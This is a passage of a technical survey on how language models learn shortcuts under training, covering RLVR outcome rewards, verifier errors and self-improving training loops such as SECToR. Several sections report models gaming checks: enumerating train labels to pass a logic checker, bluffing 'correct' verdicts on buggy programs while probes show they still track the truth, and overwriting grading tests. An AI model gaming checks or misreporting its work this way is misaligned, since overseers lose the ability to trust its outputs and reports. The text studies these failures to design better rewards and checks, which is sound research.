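Shin and colleagues also left the video in the input but blocked the text tokens from attending to it. On Perception Test, the base model kept 25% of its correct answers under the block, and the fine-tuned model kept 46%. So the two models relied on the video to different degrees despite having the same accuracy. Accuracy also changed on some topics even though the average stayed the same. For example, it fell from 78.0% to 75.0% on questions about semantics and rose from 41.5% to 45.0% on questions about memory.

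The clue seems to lie in the wording of the options. Shuffling their order in every pass through the data left the text-only gain on SSv2 almost unchanged, at 30.2 points instead of 30.5. The gain appeared in the first pass, with as few as 1,000 training questions, and in all seven models tested. Filtering could not prevent the gain because it removes only clues that the base model already uses, and fine-tuning can teach the model new ones.

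The model did not need the clue to do well. In another version of the training, Shin and colleagues recorded the base model's activations on text-only questions, found the directions that account for 95% of their energy, and removed the part of each LoRA update that responds to those directions. The resulting model scored 89.2% on SSv2 with the video and 25.3% without it, which is about chance. On Perception Test with the video, it scored 64.3%, three points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models are an example of underspecification because they have nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but very different text-only accuracy.

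Partial-input tests also work for reasoning problems in text, but they find a shortcut only if the tester removes something the shortcut does not use. In the chained arithmetic of Lin and colleagues, deleting an equation would not expose a model that adds up the numbers, because its shortcut uses every equation. Hiding the variables' names would work better, since a model that ignores them should still give the same answers.

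### What an outcome reward leaves open

When RLVR rewards only the final answer, flawed reasoning earns the full reward if it happens to reach the correct answer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question about magnets. The model describes two south poles facing each other as a north pole facing a south pole, concludes that the magnets attract, and still chooses the correct option.

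Errors like this are visible to anyone who reads the solution. It is harder to know whether the written steps affect the answer at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting off a chain of thought after k tokens and making the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability that the model then gives its original answer, and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, their measure is

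CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR (causal importance of reasoning) near 0 means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the steps.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and mathematics. They tracked CIR, a measure of how much the chain of thought influences the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the final chain of thought was neither influential nor clear enough for another model to work out the answer from it, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Brief supervised fine-tuning on good worked solutions before RLVR helped, and so did adding CIR and a measure of clarity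 to the reward.

A low CIR doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the model might carry out the intended procedure in its activations. But it does make the written steps poor evidence of whether the model uses the procedure or a shortcut. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar gap between answers and reasoning in models that take images. Training on outcome rewards raised their accuracy from 51% to 54%, while their reasoning became less reliable.

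Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot be sure of detecting accepted incorrect responses from the training logs alone. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts response y to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Assume that the checker accepts every correct response, so c ≤ R. Training uses R and never c, so changing c for some of the accepted responses leaves the model's outputs, rewards and final weights the same. A run with many accepted errors can therefore produce the same log as a run with none.

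The argument also covers right answers with bad reasoning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the developer wants valid reasoning, a checker makes an error when it accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps. We can then read c as "right for the right reason". The proof applies only to monitors whose sole information about the task is the checker's output. A person who reads the solutions has other information, and so does a developer who tests the model on problems where the shortcut fails.

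Moya and colleagues also built an example in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. The model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of correct responses, copied hints and responses that the checker rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers revealed whether about a quarter of the accepted responses were actually correct and used this information to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's test responses were correct.

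### General rules and lists of labels

The hint in that experiment was planted. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a gap that models exploited without one. In their task, a model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with a label for each train saying whether it is eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound. Two possible answers are:

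- **A genuine rule:** `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` This means that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.
- **Enumerated labels:** `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

A checker that applies the answer to the trains in the problem will accept both the genuine rule and the shortcut, because both label every train correctly. But only the genuine rule can be used to label a new train.

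To distinguish a general rule from a list of individual trains, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and check the same answer again. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the colors stay the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, while a list that uses the old names fails. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails after the renaming. The test requires only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights are not public.

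The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 20 levels of complexity. Across all models, the paper reports 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced 368 of them. Without it, the paper's counts by model come to 4 in the easier half and 128 in the harder half, so the increase with difficulty does not depend on that model. In levels 16–20, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of the problems and enumerated labels for 74%, but the original checker would have given it a score of about 77%.

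None of the eight models listed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. But this is only weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the training methods listed for OpenAI's models are presumed and the models differ in many other ways. Some models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, including OLMo-3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13. More reasoning also made shortcuts more common. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

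Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, changing only the check used for the reward. The first copy was rewarded by the original check and the second by the check after renaming. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

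This shows that a weak checker can be enough to produce the behavior, at least in this model and task. With one run per checker, we can't say how often the behavior would appear or how much its timing would vary between seeds. The study also covers only one benchmark, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

The renaming test can also miss a shortcut. A model could write a long rule that describes every eastbound train by its full set of colors and other attributes. This rule would pass the test because it doesn't use the trains' names, but it would still be a list of individual trains. Renaming exposes only shortcuts that depend on names, so training a model to pass the test could move it to a different shortcut.

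### When rewards favor the intended skill

An error in the checker does not always lead to a shortcut. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

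The starting model matters too, because RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model already produces sometimes. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. Earlier SFT can introduce these errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that first trained six models on solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the checker. Two of the six were exploiting it themselves within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The risk is different when the reward comes from a majority vote among the model's own answers, with no outside check.

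In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derived a more exact condition for one common kind of gap. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it reports a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a checker can confirm the bug by running the program. But if it says the program is correct, no test can fully confirm that. A reward for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug therefore also rewards that answer, even as a bluff, on every faulty program the tests miss.

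One example program computes the nth term of an arithmetic sequence with `a + (n - 2) * d` instead of `a + (n - 1) * d`. When `a = 1`, `n = 5` and `d = 2`, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model can avoid the reasoning needed to find an input that exposes the bug by calling every program correct.

Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. The study uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantages over the group average are

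bluff: ((n − k)/n)(b − pr)

attempt: (k/n)(pr − b).

The update thus favors attempts when pr/b > 1 and bluffs when pr/b < 1. One model in the study, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, had p = 0.735, meaning it could demonstrate the bug almost three times out of four. Training would still favor the bluff if a confirmed bug and a bluff both earned a reward of 1. To change that, the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

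Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using code, school mathematics and Datalog, a logic task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the problems where it could have bluffed. No run with pr/b above 1 was collapsed at the end.

Because p is lower on harder problems, a reward that works on easy problems can fail on hard ones. On Datalog problems with two levels of deduction, p was 0.77, so a payoff ratio r/b of 1.39 gave pr/b = 1.07, and both runs with the checker stayed honest. On problems with three levels, p was 0.66, so the same ratio gave pr/b = 0.92, and none of three runs met the researchers' standard of 60% honest verdicts. The two starting models also differed in how much SFT they had received, so difficulty was not the only change. Further training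 with a reward given only for valid proofs and refutations raised p to 0.77 on the harder task, and all three runs at the same ratio then stayed honest.

Training also changes the success rate, p. To measure how much this matters, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random and had the same average reward at the start. Only the checker's average reward rose as the attempts improved. When pr/b started at 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four checker runs but recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. In the checker runs, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b above 1. A checker can therefore teach the harder skill when pr/b starts slightly below 1, if the model improves before it stops making attempts.

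Increasing the reward for the honest verdict does not always help, because updates on faulty programs also change the model's verdicts on correct ones. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs by the end of training. The study covers models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, all trained with full fine-tuning, and many of the thresholds are based on a single run. We expect the argument about rewards to hold more widely because it is simple, but the exact threshold may not, since it also changes with the version of GRPO.

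### Shortcuts and deliberate cheating

A model can use a shortcut without any sign that it has a better method. Lin and colleagues describe models that added up numbers and ignored the variables. These models broke no instruction and exploited no flaw in a checker. Cheating differs because the model gets credit in a way that conflicts with the task, for example by overwriting the tests meant to check its code. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluation of 13 frontier models in which the rate of exploiting the scripts that graded tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

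The task was to write a rule, and a list of labeled trains is not one. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list in the form of a rule, with a condition that any train with one of several named cars would meet. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign of pressure to hide the shortcut, but they acknowledge that their test can't show whether the model represents the strategy explicitly.

The bluffing study provides more evidence about what the model represents. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to distinguish Datalog statements that follow from the rules from those that do not. In ten runs that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked a statement that follows above one that does not 92% to 99% of the time. The model still represented the distinction, but its answers no longer reflected it. This makes "bluffing" a reasonable description, although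 a probe alone cannot show that the model uses the distinction, let alone that it intends to deceive.

A better checker can remove the reward for overwriting tests, enumerating labels or bluffing, but not for a shortcut that gives the right answer to every training problem. To discourage that kind of shortcut, the developer has to add problems on which it fails or reward something other than the answer.

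## Training rounds that move on to harder problems

Training on problems where a shortcut fails requires correct answers, which a developer may not have for harder problems. One solution is to have the model solve slightly harder problems slowly, with written steps or several attempts, and then train it on the results. The model's skill in one round therefore determines the training answers in the next, and if it relies partly on a shortcut, the shortcut's answers become training data too.

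### Iterated amplification

Training in rounds of increasing difficulty goes back to iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of the model and combining the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Once it can, the person can use it to answer harder questions. The method closely resembles the training of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, except that there is no game score to aim for, and the only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

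In the experiments, a hand-written program replaced the person on five tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the model may solve the task using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, rather than learning the splitting procedure. They count this as an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient, but it also allows the model to learn a shortcut.

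### SECToR: learning to add longer numbers

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, built a loop of this kind without a person. Their system, SECToR, taught addition to ByT5, a pretrained model with 582 million weights that reads text one character at a time. The model learned two kinds of addition:

- **Direct addition:** The model writes the answer at once, as in 141 + 123 = 264.
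- **Stepwise addition:** The model removes one digit from each number. For 141 + 123, it adds 1 and 3, records 4 as the last digit of the answer, and leaves 14 + 12 as the remaining problem.

Training began with correct examples of stepwise and direct addition generated by a script, first with short numbers and then with longer ones. This phase ended at six digits, when the model could add seven-digit numbers step by step almost perfectly despite never having seen any in training. Its direct addition did not generalize to longer numbers in the same way.

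From then on, the model produced all new training data itself. For eight-digit numbers, a round works as follows:

1. The model writes stepwise examples for eight-digit problems.
2. To find a direct answer, it removes one digit stepwise and adds the remaining seven-digit numbers directly. This gives a first guess.
3. It removes another digit and adds the six-digit numbers directly, and continues until it has five guesses. The majority answer wins. Zhang and Parkes call this "simplify-then-guess".
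4. It solves both a + b and b + a in this way, and the system discards the problem if the answers differ.
5. The model trains on the surviving answers without the working, along with new stepwise examples and some shorter problems.

The model moved on to nine-digit numbers once it scored at least 75% on direct addition and 100% on stepwise addition, each on 128 held-out problems. Step 5 resembles the staged removal of written steps described earlier, except that here the training answers may be wrong.

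The loop ran for 22 rounds, from 7 to 28 digits, and then failed to learn 29-digit addition. The final model had the following accuracy on direct addition, with 100 problems per length:

| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

These figures come from a single run. In another run, with correct examples only up to five digits, self-training reached 21 digits. A smaller model with 300 million weights reached 24.

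Zhang and Parkes blame accumulated errors for the eventual failure. A wrong answer in one round becomes a training target in the next, and the retrained model makes more mistakes when it labels longer problems. They call this "error avalanching". The checks on answers have to be strict. As a rough calculation, if each round made 1% of the answers wrong and no later round corrected any, only 80% would be right after 22 rounds. To keep 98% right, each round would have to make less than 0.1% wrong.

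The study does not show that the model had learned a shortcut. The fall after 29 digits is weak evidence of one, because those problems were longer than any the model had successfully trained on.

### What voting can remove

Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each of five guesses is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.991.

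Now suppose all five guesses come from the same shortcut, which gives the right answer to 90% of problems. The guesses are then all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. Adding votes or requiring a unanimous vote would not help.

In practice, some errors may come from a shared shortcut and others from independent slips. Suppose each guess is still right 90% of the time and the errors are split evenly between the two. Voting then raises accuracy to about 94.9%, because it removes almost all the slips but none of the shortcut's errors. The labels are more accurate, but more than 97% of the remaining errors now come from the shortcut, a rule that the next model can learn.

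Even without a shortcut, SECToR's five guesses are not fully independent, because they all depend on the first digit removal and a mistake there spoils every guess. For the larger model, removing digits without voting and then comparing a + b with b + a worked about as well as voting and then making the same comparison. Zhang and Parkes speculate that errors in the voting method were more correlated.

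Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the argument. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. The probability that a vote among m answers differs from the model's more common answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

More votes therefore make the label more likely to be the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If ρ is 0.4, for example, five votes give the right label 32% of the time, while 101 votes do so only about 2% of the time. The votes alone can't show which questions have this problem, since a wrong majority can be as large as a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.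 Labels chosen by voting therefore become less reliable as a training loop moves on to harder problems.

### How a shortcut enters the next round

Suppose a model carries into a column only if the two digits immediately to the right add up to 10 or more. For 147 + 258, the middle digits add up to 9, so the model does not carry into the hundreds column. But the 7 and the 8 produce a carry that turns the 9 into a 10, so the model answers 305 instead of 405.

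SECToR's checks would often miss this error. The model also gives 305 for 258 + 147, so comparing the answers for the two orders does not expose it. Removing digits step by step corrects the error only if it reaches the columns involved. The model removes only five columns, so it never reaches most of a 20-digit sum, and all five guesses can leave out the same carry.

When the digits are random, this rule correctly answers 91% of three-digit sums and 79% of six-digit sums. The six-digit accuracy would meet SECToR's 75% requirement for direct addition, but accuracy would fall to about 25% at 30 digits.

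Wrong answers that pass the checks, such as 305, change what training rewards. When the labels are correct, a shortcut can fit them no better than the intended procedure does. When the shortcut supplies the labels, it fits all of them, while the intended procedure doesn't fit the incorrect ones. Minimizing the loss then favors the shortcut, and so would testing on a held-out set labeled by the same process.

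SECToR's model did not use this rule, since it scored 88% at 30 digits. Zhang and Parkes also found that its accuracy at that length hardly depended on the number of carries or the longest run of consecutive carries. This is good evidence that the model was not simply failing to handle carries, though it does not rule out other shortcuts.

### Going from 10 digits to 100

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) got much further with a simpler loop. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, they report that models went from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off. In each round, the model solved 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its answers together with all the earlier data. Half of each round's training examples came from the newest set. Most of the models had 14 million weights and started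 from random values.

The experiment that reached 100 digits started with correct answers for numbers of up to 16 digits and used no filter. All its numbers were written with the lowest digit first, which makes addition much easier for a model because each new digit depends on only a few nearby digits and a carry. With numbers in the usual order, and starting from correct answers for up to 10 digits, the unfiltered loop collapsed within 10 rounds.

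Two filters made harder tasks possible:

- **Length:** Wrong answers to longer problems were often too short, so this filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest one in its batch. With it, ordinary addition stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.
- **Agreement between models:** For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When five-digit numbers were multiplied by six-digit ones, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were right.

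The second filter compares models trained from different seeds, whereas SECToR's vote takes five guesses from one model. Different seeds can lead to different mistakes, and the rise from 31% to 93.3% is strong evidence that they did here. The wrong answers that still passed probably reflect mistakes the models share, because there are so many possible wrong products that four models would rarely arrive at the same one by chance.

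The filters worked best together. Without them, the models multiplied two six-digit numbers with 13.7% accuracy after seven rounds. With both, they multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. The models wrote out the intermediate steps, which made the task easier than answering directly.

In another task, models had to find the shortest path through a maze. Training started with correct answers for paths of up to nine moves, and agreement among three models kept the loop working for paths of up to 30 moves. Lee and colleagues also tried using a program to check the paths. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place. These two checks are similar to checking steps and checking outcomes.

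The researchers also added wrong answers on purpose to see how many the loop could tolerate. Small, regular errors, such as changing a few digits by one or dropping them, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This matters for shortcuts, which also produce regular errors. The models tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5.

Models also repeated old mistakes. When Lee and colleagues retested a model on problems it had mislabeled, its accuracy on them fell further in later rounds. The model still often improved on longer problems, treating the wrong answers as exceptions. Labeling errors therefore need not compound if they are rare or irregular enough.

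Nearly perfect accuracy on random 100-digit sums rules out the one-column carry rule, which would score less than 1%. It is weaker evidence that the models learned the intended procedure, because a rule that looks five columns to the right would be correct on about 99.95% of those sums. That rule fails only when five columns in a row each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right. For 4,999,999 + 1,000,001, it would give 5,000,000 instead of 6,000,000. There is no evidence that these models used such a rule, but a test on random sums would not reveal it.

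### Loops that write their own problems

A developer can make addition problems harder just by using longer numbers. More recent training loops often use a second model, the challenger, to write problems for the first, the solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes the usual way of labeling these problems. The current solver answers each problem several times, a rule such as majority voting combines the answers into a label, and the solver trains on the labeled problems. The updated solver then labels the next round's problems.

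Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, measured label accuracy in a loop of this kind. They compared Qwen3-8B-Base's majority answers with reference answers that people had checked. In the simplest version of the loop, label accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth.

The problems seem to have changed between rounds, so some of this fall may reflect harder problems. On the same fifth-round problems, however, solvers trained with the researchers' full method, DiagEvo, labeled 75% correctly. At least 10 percentage points of the simple version's errors therefore depended on how it was trained.

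DiagEvo keeps a problem only if the most common answer has a clear lead over the second. It also uses another model to find out why some attempts fail. In one example, the solver had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two values, but only one is greater than 5, as the equation requires. One attempt skipped this check. The system recorded the omission and had the challenger write problems that require the check. On a later problem, the solver rejected a false solution that it had previously accepted.

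Skipping the check is a good example of a shortcut because it does no harm when all of an equation's solutions are valid. The loop could correct it because most attempts had included the check. DiagEvo defines a failed attempt as one that disagrees with the majority, so if most attempts had skipped the check, the system would have treated the correct solution as the failure. DiagEvo also counts a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers agree often enough, which can happen when the attempts share a shortcut.

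Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7. A version without the targeted problems peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0%. Both versions stayed well above the starting model's 63.4%.

*AERO* (2026) reports a steeper decline in label quality. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of majority labels fell to 35% by the fifth round. Another way of checking answers did much better, though its accuracy also declined. The reference answers came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and may contain errors.

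A loop can also select its problems from an existing pool and leave the harder ones until later. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the average difficulty of the problems selected for a 7-billion-parameter model had risen to 7.43 by the third round, compared with 6.93 for the whole pool. The trained models improved even on the hardest problems, rated 9 to 10. The rise in average difficulty was modest, so this is a milder test than adding dozens of digits.

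### When easy-to-hard training should work

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a loop should keep improving. The theory assumes that a reliable checker removes all wrong answers, so it does not cover loops that label problems by voting. It also assumes that training stays close to the starting model, and that the model's success rate on all but a small share γ of questions is not too far below its average.

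If V is the model's accuracy in one round and n is the number of questions per round, its accuracy in the next round is, with high probability, at least

1 − γ − C/√(nV),

where C is a constant. (This leaves out a small correction for sampling.) The formula contains a feedback loop. A more accurate model passes the check more often, which gives it more data to train on and raises its guaranteed accuracy in the next round.

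With γ = 0.05 and C/√n = 0.2, for example, a model that starts at 30% accuracy has a guaranteed accuracy of about 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three. The guarantee then levels off just above 71%. A model that starts at 4% gets no useful guarantee, because too few of its answers pass the check. One that starts at 80% has a guarantee of only 73%, below its starting accuracy.

The theory's guarantee rises from round to round only if the problems are neither too hard nor too easy for the starting model (the moderate-difficulty condition). More questions widen this range, and four times as many in this example would extend it from 5%–71% to about 1%–84%. The guarantee is a lower bound, so a model outside the range may still improve.

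Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with three rounds of training on GSM8K and on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems. The table shows three of their six models.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | DeepMind Mathematics, before | DeepMind Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.0% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 30.7% | 85.1% | 92.8% |
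| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The models with the lowest and highest starting accuracy, 3.0% and 97.9%, did slightly worse after training, which is consistent with the theory. But starting accuracy does not fully explain the results. Llama almost doubled its score from 18.9%, while Qwen3-8B gained only three points from 27.5% on a different benchmark. The amount of data also mattered. With 600 questions per round instead of 2,400, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.5%.

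The second part of the theory compares an easy-to-hard curriculum with training on the same mixture of difficulties in every round. It assumes that the levels have the same order of difficulty for all models near the starting point, and that the ratio of accuracies between neighboring levels stays within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, the curriculum has a better guarantee if there are enough questions and the steps between levels are moderate. The curriculum hardly differs from the mixture if the steps are too small, and the model is not ready for the next level if they are too large.

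Experiments with Qwen3-8B mostly showed this pattern. On problems that add and subtract several numbers, a curriculum with some overlap between levels beat the fixed mixture by 17.1 points, while one with completely separate levels beat it by 10.6. On problems that ask for the whole number nearest to a root, the curriculum with some overlap beat the fixed mixture by 2.5 points, but the one with completely separate levels scored 6.6 points below it.

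When a model relies on a shortcut, problems with more steps may not be harder for it. In Lin and colleagues' chained arithmetic problems, some nine-step problems were easier for GPT-4o than three-step problems that subtracted variables. A curriculum ordered by number of steps would have put these problems in the wrong order for that model.

Shortcuts remain an issue even with a perfect checker. Suppose a model always uses a shortcut that gives the right answer to 90% of problems. The checker discards its answers to the other 10%, so the next round's training set has no wrong labels but contains only problems on which the shortcut works. In the theory, the problems on which it fails belong to the share γ, and the guarantee can never exceed 1 − γ.

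More attempts per question can bring some of these problems back, as long as the model occasionally uses the intended procedure. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.7% with one attempt per question to 32.9% with 16. If the model never uses the procedure, it needs correct solutions from another source.

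## Training rounds that reuse the same problems

SECToR and the other loops above move on to new problems as the model improves. Another widely used kind of loop returns to one fixed set of problems, usually with known answers:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct.
3. The model trains on what remains, and the next round starts from the updated model.

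Wrong answers cannot build up here as they can in SECToR, because the program compares each answer with the known correct one. The mix of problems and methods in the training data does change from round to round.

### What the filter keeps

Suppose a solution to a given problem is correct with probability α and the model makes m attempts. The derivation by Liu and colleagues includes the probability that the problem contributes anything to the training set:

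1 − (1 − α)^m.

With four attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time (α = 0.9) almost always contributes a training example, while one that it solves 2% of the time (α = 0.02) does so only 8% of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance for the harder problem rises to 73%. Easy problems are favored even more if the loop keeps every correct solution. In 50 attempts, the easy problem then supplies about 45 training examples and the hard one about one.

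One remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme with two attempts per problem in the first pass, ten in the second and 100 in the third, with each pass concentrating on harder problems. This raises the share of hard problems but does not change the mix of methods the model uses to solve them.

The filter treats all correct solutions to a problem the same, so if nine in ten use the same method, about nine in ten of the training examples for that problem will too. Rare methods can also disappear by chance. A method that appears in 2% of solutions will be missing from a sample of 50 about 36% of the time.

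Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 95% of its solutions and the intended procedure in 5%. The shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of the training problems, and the intended procedure to all of them. Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of intended solutions to shortcut solutions by 1/0.9. If the model learns to reproduce the filtered mixture on every problem, the intended procedure's share rises from 5% to only 8.2% after five rounds. The filter favors the intended procedure so weakly that chance, or a small difference in how easily the model learns the two methods, could outweigh its effect.

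### Three training methods compared

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran this kind of loop on LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using full fine-tuning. The models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the scores. The first round was ordinary SFT on the solutions in each dataset. In later rounds, the model wrote 50 solutions per problem and trained on them in one of three ways:

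- **Iterative SFT** trains on the correct solutions.
- **Iterative DPO** (direct preference optimization) pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and makes the correct one more likely relative to the other.
- **Iterative SFT-DPO** alternates between the two.

The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy after the first round and in the best later round. MATH is a set of competition math problems, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MBPP tests writing short Python programs.

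| Benchmark | First round | SFT | DPO | SFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

These figures slightly overstate the gains because they come from the round with the highest benchmark score. Accuracy levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds across the three models.

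Other loops stop improving even sooner. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 models judge their own answers instead of comparing them with known ones. Discarding the answers a model judged wrong made the remaining set more accurate at first, but this gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained on its own labels improved for three rounds and then declined slightly over the next two.

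### The gap between difficulty levels

A plateau on the training benchmark says little about harder problems. Wu and colleagues therefore took the Mistral-7B models trained on GSM8K and tested them on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. They measured the gap between the easiest and hardest levels as

gap = (A₁ − A₅) / A₁,

where A₁ is accuracy on level 1 and A₅ is accuracy on level 5. A gap of 0 means equal accuracy on both levels, and a gap of 1 means that the model solves no level 5 problems. The numbers in this example are invented:

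| | Level 1 | Level 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further rounds | 60% | 20% | 0.67 |
| After, outcome A | 75% | 21% | 0.72 |
| After, outcome B | 75% | 15% | 0.80 |

The gap widens in both outcomes, but the model gets worse at the hardest problems only in outcome B, so anyone who reports the gap should also report the two accuracies.

Iterative SFT and SFT-DPO reduced overall accuracy on the algebra problems over successive rounds. Iterative DPO raised it but widened the accuracy gap between simpler and harder problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved accuracy by fitting simpler problems at the expense of harder ones. The wider gap is better evidence that DPO fit the simpler problems than that it hurt performance on the harder ones, since a gap can widen without any loss on hard problems.

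A shortcut could produce this pattern, but the study does not identify one. The models could also have forgotten some algebra while training on GSM8K, or lost alternative methods that the harder problems require. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity may be the cause.

In each round, the researchers sampled 50 solutions per problem and measured how varied the wording, meaning and equations were. All three kinds of diversity declined under all three training methods, for both correct and incorrect solutions. The loss of diversity and the poor transfer therefore occurred together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

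### New ability or better selection

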